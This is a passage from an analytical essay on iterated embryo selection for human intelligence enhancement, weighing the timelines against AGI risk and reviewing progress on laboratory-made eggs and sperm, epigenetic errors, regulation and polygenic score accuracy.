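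The main moral objection is also about parenthood. Sparrow describes children born through IES as "orphaned at conception", because their immediate genetic ancestors would be embryos that never became people. EPPC's *Preimplantation Genetic Testing and In Vitro Gametogenesis* (2025), from a think tank in Washington, objects even to same-sex couples using laboratory gametes, because it holds that children have a right to a genetic mother and father. Sparrow answers that children conceived with donated sperm seem to do well if their social parents love them, and that the objection would also rule out anonymous donation. Douglas (2014), in *Stem cell-derived gametes, iterated in vitro reproduction, and genetic parenthood*, questions whether the children would be orphans. Identical twins come from an embryo that split in two, yet nobody calls that embryo their parent. If early embryos are not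 yet human beings, as some philosophers hold, the donors could be the parents even after ten rounds in the laboratory. This reply is most convincing when one couple supplies all the genes, but inbreeding is also worst in that case.

### Reaching a similar result in one step

IES may not be necessary. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* lists several other approaches as plausible within about two decades, including chromosome selection and editing many genes at once.

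Chromosome selection would make better use of the variation within a single couple. People have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and an egg or sperm normally receives a random mixture from each pair. The favorable and unfavorable variants it receives largely cancel out, so siblings differ less than they could. If a laboratory could choose the better chromosome from every pair in both parents, the expected gain would be about 40 IQ points with perfect prediction and 21 with an accuracy of 0.53. These figures treat the chromosomes as equally important and ignore the mixing within pairs. The gain is about the same as from four rounds of IES with one couple, and the child would still get half of their genes from each parent. However, nobody knows how to read the DNA of an egg or sperm without destroying it. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates a gain of about 2 SD, or 30 points, if someone finds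 a way and combines it with embryo selection.

Editing would change an embryo's genes directly. It could add variants that neither parent has, but each change would have a small effect, so a large gain would require a great many edits. Editors would also need to know which variants affect the trait. Embryo selection does not require this knowledge, because a polygenic score can use markers that lie close to those variants and are usually inherited with them. Editing only a marker would not change the trait. *SRG 4* mentions a related proposal from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, genetic "spell-checking", which targets the mutations found throughout everyone's genome.

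Mathews, another of Sparrow's commentators, argued that rapid progress in editing would remove the need for IES. Sparrow accepted in 2014 that this might already have happened, but thought people might still see IES as safer and more natural, since it produces only gene combinations that could have arisen through ordinary reproduction. If editing or chromosome selection replaced IES, the first trained researchers could arrive about 26 years after the procedure instead of 31.

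## The view that a delay of decades is acceptable

A wait of 26 or 31 years is too long for a rapid takeoff, but supporters of enhancement need not want one. Parents who choose an embryo with a low risk of heart disease get the result they wanted if the child grows up healthy, whether or not the child does research. Even people who want enhanced researchers can accept the delay if the problem they want solved will still exist in thirty or forty years.

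For most writers who defend the delay, that problem is AI. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at almost any intellectual task and improve itself, and they fear that it would kill everyone or permanently take control. Preventing this would require solving alignment, the problem of building an AI that reliably does what people want, and they doubt that today's researchers are clever enough to solve it. They therefore judge the delay by whether enhanced people would arrive before AGI does.

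### Fifteen years is too soon

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026) replies to people who think AGI will come too soon for genetic enhancement to help. Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on alignment, concedes that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years, because even brilliant children born today would still be growing up. Benson-Tilsen would switch to enhancing adults if that looked faster, but doubts that it would be.

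The rest of the argument depends on how sure anyone can be that AGI will arrive within those 15 years. Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody has good grounds for putting that chance above 80 per cent. In Benson-Tilsen's view, today's systems got most of their abilities by imitating human writing, and people are still much better at learning from a few examples and forming new concepts. Rapid progress therefore doesn't show that developers have already found most of the ideas they need for AGI. AI that writes code speeds up research only where coding is the bottleneck.

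One commenter objected that AI models in 2026 were discovering new theorems. Benson-Tilsen answered that AI's ability to prove theorems had never been in doubt. But AI systems now prove results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and such proofs often need new concepts, which AI is supposed to be bad at producing. The case against short timelines is therefore weaker than the *FAQ* suggests, although 80 per cent is still a confident forecast about something nobody has built.

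Benson-Tilsen's practical advice applies as long as there is some chance that AGI is decades away. An earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, recommends working on plans for AGI arriving in 20 or 50 years as well as within ten.

### Forty years or fifty

Suppose that enhanced people would end the danger from AGI 50 years from now, and that extra funding today could bring this forward to year 40. The funding then makes a difference only if AGI would have arrived between those two dates. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, *h*, the probability of this is

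(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

Benson-Tilsen calculates that the ten-year head start removes about 5 percentage points of risk at 5 per cent a year, and about 1 percentage point at 10 per cent a year.

These figures assume that AGI would certainly be disastrous without enhanced people and certainly safe with them. The last column instead uses invented numbers, with AGI ending in disaster half the time without enhanced people, and enhanced people preventing one in five of those disasters. The benefit is then a tenth as large.

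| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance of AGI within 15 years | Chance of AGI between years 40 and 50 | Risk removed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| 10% | 79% | 1.0% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 54% | 5.2% | 0.5 |
| 2% | 26% | 8.2% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 14% | 6.4% | 0.6 |

If the yearly chance of AGI rises from 5 per cent to 20 per cent, the head start becomes over four hundred times less valuable. Its value also shrinks if the chance falls much below 2 per cent, because AGI would then probably come after year 50 and there would be less need to hurry.

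Lowering the risk of everyone dying by half a percentage point is equivalent, on average, to saving about 40 million of the people now alive. But if spending the same money on AI safety research would lower the risk by 0.3 points regardless of when AGI arrived (another invented figure), enhancement would be the better choice in the bottom three rows and the worse one in the top two. Benson-Tilsen expects money and talent to achieve more in enhancement because so few people work on it, and asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person in AI safety or the third in speeding up enhancement.

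Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI may also understate the case for enhancement. Someone who expects AGI soon might think that either current methods will produce it quickly or the field will be stuck for a long time. Suppose they give AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving in the next 15 years and, if it doesn't, a 2 per cent chance in each later year until it does. The chance that it arrives between years 40 and 50 is then 2.2 per cent. That is more than twice the figure for a constant 10 per cent a year, which gives almost the same chance of AGI within 15 years.

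*The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), which Benson-Tilsen published under the name tsvibt, gives a more detailed model. In the model, once the enhancement method exists, nothing happens for 20 years while the children grow up. They then have to complete ten stages of research, one after another, averaging two years each. If the yearly chance of AGI is 5 per cent, having the method in five years instead of ten reduces the risk by 2.3 percentage points.

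The same assumptions imply that even if the method were ready in five years, the enhanced researchers would finish their training before AGI arrives only about one time in ten. If growing up and training took 25 years instead of 20, all the model's estimates of benefit would fall by 23 per cent. The model also assumes that enhancement does not affect when AGI arrives, which its critics dispute.

Enhancement could have a benefit even before the children grow up, since people might have less reason to gamble on AGI if they could see that enhancement was on track to deliver cures and new technology. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this effect would be large, because many AI developers also want money or status.

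### Stopping AI while people get smarter

The simplest way to make the delay acceptable would be to stop AI in the meantime. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), proposes this. It compares today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could not tell a real method of making gold from one that only seemed to work. Chemists could learn from failure, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) might kill everyone. People somewhat smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann might be able to tell when they were fooling themselves.

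Yudkowsky and Soares don't think enhanced people could win a race against AI companies over the next six years, and they say their proposal is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". Governments would first have to shut down frontier AI development, and the enhanced researchers might then need decades to do the work. They say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they want other approaches explored as well.

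Benson-Tilsen uses the same idea to answer people who want a pause but have no plan for using it. A pause delays the danger without removing it, so somebody still has to solve the underlying problem. If enhancement is the only way to solve it, having enhanced researchers a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

A pause in AI development would greatly improve the chances that enhanced children grow up before AGI arrives. If it cut the yearly chance of AGI from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of reaching year 40 without AGI would rise from 13 to 67 per cent. But if the pause ended in 2040 and the yearly chance went back to 5 per cent, the 67 per cent would fall to 23.

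The year 2040 comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. A child conceived today would be 12 or 13 when it arrives. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8 per cent of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s, even with this slowdown. The delays that AI developers have announced are much shorter.

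The scenario also outlines a longer shutdown called Plan S. One commenter in the *AI 2040* discussion thought the main argument against it was that the agreement would eventually break down and the race would restart. The commenter suggested destroying many of the existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories depend on. Rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years, long enough for governments to revive the agreement. One of the scenario's authors thought the idea might be as good as their own plan, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a much bigger advantage if nobody else had any.

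The commenter expected AGI to go better if people built it a hundred years from now, especially if they did some genetic engineering in the meantime. But waiting for even the first enhanced cohort to grow up would require a pause that lasts through several changes of government in every country that could build AGI.

### At least forty years for everyone

Another participant asked why the scenario's Plan S didn't include human enhancement, and argued that a world whose IQ distribution was 3 SD higher would have options that nobody today can imagine. One of the scenario's authors replied that raising the whole population by that much would take at least about 40 years, even if everything moved extremely quickly. Most people would accept the technology only after the first enhanced children had grown up, so the change would take at least two generations. The author thought the change was very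 unlikely even within 60 years.

The delay may be longer than 40 years. If most parents began to use enhancement 20 years from now, their children would be about 20 in year 40, and most older adults would be unenhanced. It would take roughly another 45 years for enhanced people to make up the whole workforce.

This objection is strong against waiting for a wiser society but weaker against Benson-Tilsen's plan, which needs far fewer people. Benson-Tilsen imagines a world with ten times as many people at the level of today's 10,000 smartest, or about 100,000 people. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the number of children born each year.

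A commenter on *New cause area*, a shorter appeal by Benson-Tilsen, suggests instead aligning AI first and then using it to develop enhancement quickly and safely. This would avoid the wait only if people can align AI without enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people can't, and that an AI clever enough to solve alignment for us would already be dangerous.

### A few centuries against a long future

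Some people would accept an even longer delay because humanity might have a very long future. If it could last another million years, waiting three centuries for safe AI would use only 0.03 per cent of that time. Lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would outweigh the wait. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce this risk.

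Humanity would also have to survive other dangers during the delay, such as wars and engineered diseases. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined. It adds that war or a hardware overhang could make AI itself more dangerous. A hardware overhang builds up if chips keep improving during a pause, which allows a sudden jump in AI capability when the pause ends.

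*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers a case in which safety research lowers the risk from AI by 10 per cent a year, while other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. On those figures, waiting reduces the overall risk until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1 per cent. If the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent, this takes about 38 years.

With enhancement, by contrast, the risk might hardly fall until the children had grown up. Suppose AGI built today would have a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction, and safe AGI would remove all other dangers. The table shows how much the wait would have to reduce the risk from AI to break even.

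| Yearly risk from other dangers | AI risk needed after 40 years | AI risk needed after 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 49.8% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 48% | 32% |
| 1% | 25% | impossible |

A wait of 40 years is easy to justify unless other dangers are severe, but a wait of three centuries is much harder. If the risk of extinction were 1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 5 per cent chance of surviving that long.

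The long-future argument also depends on extinction becoming unlikely afterwards. *Summary*, a digest of the paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, points out that continuing risk reduces the value of later centuries. If every century carried a 10 per cent chance of extinction, humanity would last about ten centuries on average, and a three-century delay would no longer be negligible.

People alive today have their own reasons to object to a long wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only their interests. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure ageing. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it and 1,400 years with it. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately gives people a longer life on average when

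(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safety research, the best delay is usually a few months or a few years.

A 40-year pause would last for the rest of the average person's life, so it is very hard to defend on these terms, with two exceptions. One is if disaster is almost certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, because the risk may then be above the 97 per cent threshold. The other is if a medical breakthrough were about to slow ageing by 90 per cent. Bostrom thinks that waiting 50 years might then make sense, because most people would live to see the end of the wait.

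### Whether enhanced people would speed up AI

Enhanced people might also build AGI sooner. In answers published by The Conversation in 2014, Bostrom said that smarter people would make faster progress in computer science and so "hasten the day when machines overtake us". He still thought enhancement would probably be good on balance, because more competent people would be in charge when that happened.

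The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was less sure. Its post *New Paper*, about Shulman and Bostrom's study, said that iterated embryo selection might be one of very few ways to make people smart enough to affect the outcome, but that it was unclear whether the effect would be for better or worse. A smarter humanity might be wiser and more careful. But AGI research is easier than safety research to divide among many people working in parallel, so a larger supply of able people might help AGI research more than safety research.

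Recent critics point to the part clever people already play in developing AI. *AI 2040* noted that AI companies employ many people with very high IQs, and raised the concern that enhanced people would race to superintelligence even faster. A commenter on the *FAQ* wrote that attempts to interest more brilliant people in the dangers of AGI had mainly sped up its development.

One of several replies in Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) is a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would make the world safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one. This is a fair challenge, but laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change could disrupt them even if a higher level would be better in the long run.

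Another reply is that safety depends more on good ideas than building AGI does. People who want to build AGI can fail many times and try again, but the first AGI that is powerful enough to be dangerous has to be safe. That takes foresight, which Benson-Tilsen expects intelligence to improve. A small number of extraordinary thinkers may indeed help safety more, but a large number of slightly cleverer people might do more for AGI, where the work is easier to divide. If so, the argument works better for the much larger gains that iterated selection might bring than for the few IQ points that embryo selection can add today.

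Benson-Tilsen also expects much smarter AI researchers to see the danger more clearly, and others to find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who are obviously more able. Many of today's researchers have heard the warnings and carried on, so their behavior gives this view little support. Benson-Tilsen accepts that clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. Yudkowsky and Soares add that enhanced people would have the same emotions as the rest of us, though they take the possibility of a power grab seriously. Benson-Tilsen has collected the arguments that enhancement would increase the risk, and in *New cause area* says enhancement is likely, but not certain, to help.

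The length of childhood limits both the benefits of enhancement and the harm it could do by speeding up AI research. If AGI arrives within 15 years, children enhanced now will have done nothing to speed it up. If a pause on AI development holds until they are adults, they can speed up only the research that the pause does not stop. Benson-Tilsen thinks governments could ban large training runs but probably not theoretical work, which needs little equipment. Theoretical work depends heavily on new ideas, so enhanced people might speed it up more than any other kind of AI research.

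## Whether human eggs and sperm can be made in the laboratory, and how quickly

Iterated embryo selection depends on turning stem cells from an embryo into working eggs and sperm. Scientists have done this in mice but never in humans. In 2026 several groups got further with human cells than anyone had before, and their results allow a better estimate of how long each round takes than Sparrow's four to six months.

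### Mouse eggs from skin

In 2016 Hikabe and colleagues, working with the Japanese biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi, made mouse eggs from skin cells. The Verge Today's *Mouse eggs skin stem cells infertility research* (2016) reports that the team took cells from the tails of ten-week-old females, turned them into stem cells, and used chemicals to make these develop into immature eggs. They added ovarian tissue from mouse foetuses to help the eggs mature, then fertilised them and placed the embryos in surrogate mothers. The 1,348 embryos produced eight pups, a success rate of 0.6 per cent. Asimov Press' *Making Eggs Without Ovaries*, a 2024 essay by a researcher who works on human eggs, puts the rate in the early mouse experiments at 1 to 3 per cent.

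Many embryos would have failed even if they had come from ordinary eggs. *Skin-derived stem cells as a source of primordial germ cell- and oocyte-like* reviews earlier work by Hayashi's team in which laboratory-made germ cells produced pups about 4 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for ordinary eggs from three-week-old mice.

The few mice that survived seem to have been healthy. Conception, a company that collaborates with Hayashi, reports in its 2026 announcement *The first early human eggs from stem cells* that they lived normal lifespans and had healthy pups. The method is also fast, taking around two months to get from mouse stem cell to fertilisable egg, according to Landecker and Clark's 2026 commentary *Considerations for the future of in vitro gametogenesis in fertility care*.

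The team also made new stem-cell lines from the eggs they had grown, according to a 2020 paper from the UK's fertility regulator, the HFEA. The female line had therefore gone from stem cell to egg and back to stem cell in a dish, which is one round of the cycle that IES would repeat. In 2023 Hayashi's team made eggs from male mouse stem cells that had lost their Y chromosome and duplicated their X. If that worked in humans, a laboratory could cross its two best embryos even if both were male.

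Mouse sperm might take even less time to make. In another 2016 experiment, researchers reportedly turned stem cells into sperm-like cells in two weeks and injected them into eggs, producing fertile offspring. Some scientists doubted the result, according to Scientific American's *Functional Artificial Mouse Sperm Created in a Dish, Scientists Claim*.

### The cells around the egg

An egg grows inside a follicle, a small ball of support cells that supply it with nutrients and the signals it needs at each stage. Hikabe's team took these support cells from mouse foetuses. Taking them from human foetuses would be ethically fraught and impractical, and mouse support cells can sustain human eggs only through the early stages of development.

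One solution is to make the support cells from stem cells as well. Yoshino and colleagues did this for mouse ovaries in 2021, and Sato, Yoshino and colleagues did it for the testis in 2026 (*Generation of functionally competent testicular somatic cells from pluripotent stem cells*).

The other solution is to give the egg what it needs directly, without support cells. *Scientists recreate mouse egg cell development without ovarian support cells*, from ASHBi, a Kyoto University institute, reports that a Japanese and French team did this with mouse stem cells in 2025. The eggs reached the stage just before the final steps of meiosis. Landecker and Clark think the same may become possible with human cells, but researchers must first find out which signals from the support cells carry human eggs through meiosis. If they succeed, a laboratory could grow eggs in a standard liquid, which would make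 it much easier to repeat the process round after round.

### The first early human eggs

A human egg starts as a primordial germ cell, which forms about two weeks after conception. These cells move to the developing ovary and multiply into oogonia, losing many of the chemical marks on their DNA. The oogonia enter meiosis, then pause, each in its own tiny follicle. After puberty some follicles begin to grow, and the eggs inside them mature.

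Researchers are working through these stages in order. The first reliable methods for making human cells that resemble primordial germ cells came in 2015. In 2018 Mitinori Saitou's team in Kyoto reached the next stage, oogonia, by growing such cells for up to 120 days with ovarian cells from mouse foetuses.

Conception announced in June 2026 that it had reached the next stage. Its scientists turned blood cells into stem cells, then used those to make both future eggs and ovarian support cells. Together these formed "mini-ovaries", small balls of tissue that the company grows by the thousand. Inside them, the proteins that pair up chromosomes formed long, continuous tracks along the chromosomes, as they should in early meiosis. Genes for the egg's protective shell also switched on. Some of the cells then formed primordial follicles, each with an early egg inside a single layer of support cells.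 The company believes it is the first to make human follicles entirely from stem cells.

This is good evidence that human cells can start meiosis in a dish, but cells that start it correctly may still end up with the wrong chromosomes. A human egg completes meiosis only after fertilisation, so scientists will have to grow mature eggs to find out whether this happens.

Conception's biggest remaining step is to grow its follicles to the size at which an IVF doctor would collect the eggs. The company has already grown follicles from donated human tissue to that size and thinks doing the same with its own "should be quite doable". But when other researchers first matured human eggs from ovarian tissue in the laboratory, the polar bodies, small cells into which an egg discards spare chromosomes, were at least twice normal size. Saitou called the eggs "clearly abnormal", according to Smithsonian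 Magazine's *Researchers Mature Human Eggs in the Lab for the First Time*.

In mice, eggs grown from the ovaries of newborns led to live pups as early as 1996, according to the review *Complete in vitro oogenesis*. By April 2024, no human birth had come from follicles grown in the laboratory. The Asimov Press essay attributes this to a shortage of patients for clinical trials, so biology may not be the only reason.

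### Sperm from mice and from testicular tissue

Sperm are harder to grow than eggs in one respect, because they develop inside long, thin tubes that a random clump of cells will not form. Each testis contains about 600 metres of these tubes.

A University of Pennsylvania team got around this problem by using mice. *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*, from EARA, an association that supports animal research, describes the experiment, which was published in July 2026. The team turned adult human and macaque cells into early germ cells and mixed them with cells from developing mouse testes. The mixture formed structures similar to the tubes that produce sperm, and the team transplanted these structures into live mice. The human and macaque cells then became spermatogonia, the cells from which sperm develop. Some began meiosis, but none became sperm.

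In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study attempting to generate spermatogonia*, the geneticist Harry Leitch called this an important advance, partly because the team had compared its cells with natural ones from humans and other primates. Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026) calls it the most advanced stage yet reached toward making functional human sperm.

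Paterna Biosciences (2026), a company in Utah, says it has grown working human sperm outside the body and used them to fertilise eggs and form embryos. Jon Oatley, a biologist who has studied sperm for 25 years, told The Salt Lake Tribune (*Utah company says it has grown human sperm in a lab*, 2026) that the findings were hard to judge before peer review. He said that in some animal experiments, laboratory sperm had looked normal but had the wrong number of chromosomes. The French company Kallistem made a similar claim in 2015, but outside researchers questioned whether its cells were fully developed, and the company never showed that they could fertilise an egg.

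*Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, November 2026) reports on researchers who examined such claims and the scientific and safety problems that remain.

Even if Paterna is right, its method would not be enough for IES. According to the blog post *Have we reached the reproductive frontier of lab-grown sperm?*, the company starts with sperm stem cells taken from testicular tissue. A week-old embryo has no testes, so it could not supply these cells. The Pennsylvania team has completed the earlier step of turning ordinary stem cells into spermatogonia, so the two methods might eventually be combined. But the Pennsylvania cells developed inside a mouse, and nobody knows whether Paterna's method would work on them.

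### A skin cell's nucleus in a donated egg

Researchers at Oregon Health & Science University skip most of egg development by removing the nucleus from a donated egg and putting in the nucleus of a skin cell. Scientific Frontline's *Researchers develop functional eggs from human skin cells* (2025) compares this step to the cloning of Dolly the sheep. The skin cell's nucleus has 46 chromosomes, but an egg should pass on only 23. The researchers therefore inject a sperm and use an electric pulse and a drug to make the egg discard about half of the skin cell's chromosomes. Once the donated egg and the skin cell are ready, making the new egg takes less than a day.

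About 8 per cent of the fertilised eggs became blastocysts, the stage at which a laboratory could extract stem cells. At that rate, ten blastocysts would take about 125 donated eggs. All the embryos had the wrong chromosomes.

The eggs kept an average of 23 of the skin cell's chromosomes, according to CHERA's *Induction of experimental cell division to generate cells with reduced chromosome ploidy*. But an egg needs exactly one chromosome from each of the 23 pairs, and this method selects them at random. If each chromosome had an independent 50% chance of staying, about one egg in 8 million would get a correct set.

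An earlier mouse study, *Induction of somatic cell haploidy by premature cell division* (Mikhalchenko, Marti Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), suggests a possible cause. Chromosomes often separated correctly in inbred mice but not in hybrids, so the two chromosomes of a pair apparently have to be very similar for the egg to sort them. This is a problem for selection, which needs the two to differ.

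The method also leaves out recombination, in which the chromosomes of a pair swap pieces during meiosis. Siblings would still differ without it, because each would inherit a different mix of whole chromosomes. But a helpful variant would stay attached to any harmful ones on the same chromosome, however many rounds the laboratory ran.

This puts a ceiling on the gain. Spread over 46 chromosomes, the genetic SD of 10.6 IQ points comes to about 1.6 points for each. Ten donors have 20 copies of each chromosome between them, and the best of 20 is on average 1.87 SD above the mean. If neither eggs nor sperm had undergone recombination, the most a laboratory could do is fill the line with the best copy of every chromosome. With the prediction accuracy of 0.53 used earlier, the ceiling is

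46 × 1.87 × 1.56 × 0.53 ≈ 71 points.

Ten ordinary rounds with ten donors would add about 55 points, so the ceiling would slow progress before stopping it. For a single couple, the ceiling is about 39 points, slightly less than the 42 that ten ordinary rounds would add.

A more immediate limit is that the method makes only eggs. Without laboratory sperm, every round would need sperm from a living man, whose genes would dilute the earlier gains. If the line stands G points above average and the sperm donors D points, one more round of selecting the best of ten embryos brings the line to

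(G + D) / 2 + 6.

The line never gets more than 12 points above the donors, however often the laboratory repeats this, and even that gain would require fixing the chromosome errors. The method is attractive because a round could take as little as five weeks, most of it spent growing new stem cells.

### Seven months to a year per round

The results with human cells suggest that a full round of IES would take longer than Sparrow thought. Turning human stem cells into oogonia or the male equivalent takes about four months, which is Sparrow's fastest estimate for the whole round. This is the slowest step that anyone has timed. Growing the egg to maturity could take even longer, but nobody has yet done that with a human egg made from stem cells.

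The early stages take the same four months for sperm. Sparrow's figure of 35 to 70 days covered only the later stages, so the total is five or six months.

The next table adds Sparrow's minimum of 35 days for growing an embryo and its stem cells. The time from oogonia to a mature egg is a guess. Two months would be very fast, since mouse cells take that long for the whole process. The last column includes pregnancy and 25 years of growing up and training.

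| How the egg develops | Time to a mature egg | Time per round | Ten rounds | Until the people produced finish training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut to oogonia, then 2 months | 2 months | 3 months | 3 years | 29 years |
| 4 months to oogonia, then 2 months | 6 months | 7 months | 6 years | 32 years |
| 4 months to oogonia, then 8 months | 12 months | 13 months | 11 years | 37 years |
| Near the body's own pace | 3 years | 3 years 1 month | 31 years | 57 years |

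The two middle rows seem the most reasonable for now. They add one to six years to the earlier estimate of 31, so growing up would still account for most of the wait.

The scenario in the last row is a real possibility. A human ovary takes about 15 years to develop fully, compared with nine weeks for a mouse ovary, and the Asimov Press essay estimates that copying the human process exactly would take at least several years. If each round took that long, ten rounds would take longer than raising and educating the resulting children.

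The first row relies on a shortcut that the essay's author is developing. It uses a chemical and a genetic modification to turn human stem cells into oogonia-like cells in five days. The author has also taken human cells partway through meiosis. The four months are therefore probably not a fixed biological minimum, though a faster method is useful only if it produces good eggs.

### Errors that could build up

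Poor egg quality is already the main problem in mice, and a major cause is faulty epigenetic marks, the chemical tags on DNA that help switch genes on and off. The body erases many of these marks as germ cells develop and adds new ones as the egg grows. If this goes wrong, a child can have a serious disorder such as Angelman syndrome even with a normal DNA sequence. A polygenic score would not reveal the fault, so a laboratory could pick the embryo with the highest score and find that it could not become a healthy child.

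A low birth rate would matter less in the early rounds of IES, where embryos only have to supply stem cells, provided that each embryo did not pass its faults on to the next. Sparrow suggested that it might not, because making new gametes resets the marks. Suppose each round adds *e* new errors, and the next reset removes a share *c* of those already there. Over many rounds the number of errors levels off at

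e / c.

If the reset removes 90 per cent of old errors, the total settles 11 per cent above the number from a single round. If it removes half, the total settles at twice that number. If it removes none, ten rounds leave ten times as many errors as one.

Laboratories reset the marks badly. Landecker and Clark list incomplete reprogramming among the reasons why mouse eggs made from stem cells are poor. A laboratory that resets the marks badly will probably both add more errors and remove fewer.

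Murase, Yokogawa and colleagues (2024), in *In vitro reconstitution of epigenetic reprogramming in the human germ line*, reproduced the resetting of epigenetic marks in early human germ cells. Researchers won't know whether the marks are then rewritten correctly until they can grow a mature egg. The healthy offspring of Hayashi's mice are encouraging, but their parents came from only one laboratory generation of eggs and were among the few embryos that survived. A better test of Sparrow's idea would be to run the mouse cycle ten times in a row and see whether the birth rate fell.

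Faster methods may make the problem worse. The five-day shortcut erases marks with a chemical, so the laboratory would have to make sure that the right marks came back. The Oregon method uses the chromosomes of a skin cell, which never go through the resetting that happens in a developing egg, so repeating it would lose the protection Sparrow was counting on.

Laboratories could also look for errors in epigenetic marks and repair them. Testing an embryo's marks without destroying it is difficult, but IES grows many stem cells from each embryo, and scientists could destroy some of those cells to test them. The final embryo has to stay intact, so it could not be tested this way. Researchers can already add or remove marks at chosen places in the genome, and have used this to produce mice whose chromosomes all came from an egg. Editing marks across the whole genome is still hard.

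### Making embryos for research

Many countries forbid scientists to grow human embryos for more than 14 days. This is the best-known legal limit on embryo research, but it would hardly affect IES because an embryo can supply stem cells after about seven days. The UK is considering extending its limit to 28 days, which would make little difference for the same reason.

Restrictions on creating embryos matter much more, because every round of IES creates new ones. Landecker and Clark expect that researchers could not legally fertilise laboratory-made gametes in Germany, which prohibits research on embryos, or in California, which has a policy against creating embryos for research. Eleven US states, including Michigan and Missouri, ban the kind of nuclear transfer that the Oregon method uses, even for research.

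Many scientists also follow the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues explain in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (2021). Scientists may try to make human gametes with little extra oversight, but need approval from a specialised review before fertilising them. They may not use the gametes to produce a child, because the society considers this unsafe for now. In 2021 the society also removed growing human embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited research. The guidelines are not law, but a team that ignored them might struggle to get funding or publish its work.

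A laboratory could therefore be allowed to carry out the early rounds of IES in some places but not to implant the final embryo. According to the fertility researcher Allan Pacey, the UK would have to change its law before laboratory-made sperm could legally be used in fertility treatment. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration does not accept proposals to modify the genome of eggs, sperm or embryos. Paterna's sperm are unmodified, but the company is still looking for a way to get them approved there.

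Public opinion could also be an obstacle. Many people in Landecker and Clark's focus groups disliked the idea of making large numbers of embryos to test and discard them. Even the small programme described earlier, with twenty embryos in each of ten rounds, would discard nearly all two hundred.

### When clinics might use them

Forecasts vary with the starting material and the forecaster's commercial interests. Paterna hopes to offer its laboratory-made sperm outside the United States in 2029, for between $5,000 and $12,000. PET's *Towards the creation of sperm and eggs in the lab* reports that Hayashi, who starts from stem cells that can become any tissue, estimated that viable human sperm were about seven years away. Hayashi made the estimate after 2023 work on male mice, so it points to the early 2030s.

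In April 2024, the Asimov Press essay expressed hope that the first laboratory-grown human eggs were a year or two away. Conception produced early eggs about two years later, but they are still immature, so the forecast was somewhat optimistic. Progress is slow partly because each experiment takes a long time. If growing an egg takes six months, a team that learns from each attempt before starting the next can make only two attempts a year.

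A working egg would not immediately lead to a treatment. The essay's author expects regulators to require healthy births in other primates before any human trial, and Conception also plans more animal studies. Langtree (2026), in *Conception Grows First Early Human Eggs From Stem Cells*, gives no date for clinical use but says it is probably years away. Landecker and Clark do not assume the technology will ever reach the clinic.

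IES could begin before clinics offered laboratory-made gametes to patients, because the early rounds take place in a dish. If laboratories could make both working eggs and working sperm by 2032, and one started IES immediately at seven months per round, it would finish ten rounds in 2038. The first children would finish training as researchers in about 2064. This assumes that regulators would be satisfied by 2038 that the embryos were safe to implant. Each year of further testing would delay the first researchers by a year.

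## Whether selection can run ahead of people who have grown up

Ten rounds of IES at seven months each would take about six years. Even if the laboratory implanted some first-round embryos immediately, the oldest children would be only about four when it chose the last set of parents. Nearly every choice would therefore depend on a polygenic score calculated from ordinary adults. Dairy breeders have chosen bulls by their DNA since 2009 with great success, but they are only about two generations ahead of their records, while IES would be ten or more generations ahead.

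### How a score goes out of date

Most of the variants in a polygenic score are only markers for nearby variants that affect the trait. When chromosomes swap pieces in meiosis, a marker can become separated from its causal variant, but its weight in the score stays the same. If the two separate in 1 per cent of meioses, 90 per cent of the links survive ten rounds of meiosis, but only 35 per cent survive if they separate in 10 per cent. *Genomic selection and genetic gain for nut yield*, a study of macadamia trees, cites an estimate that recombination lowers accuracy by around 5 per cent per generation.

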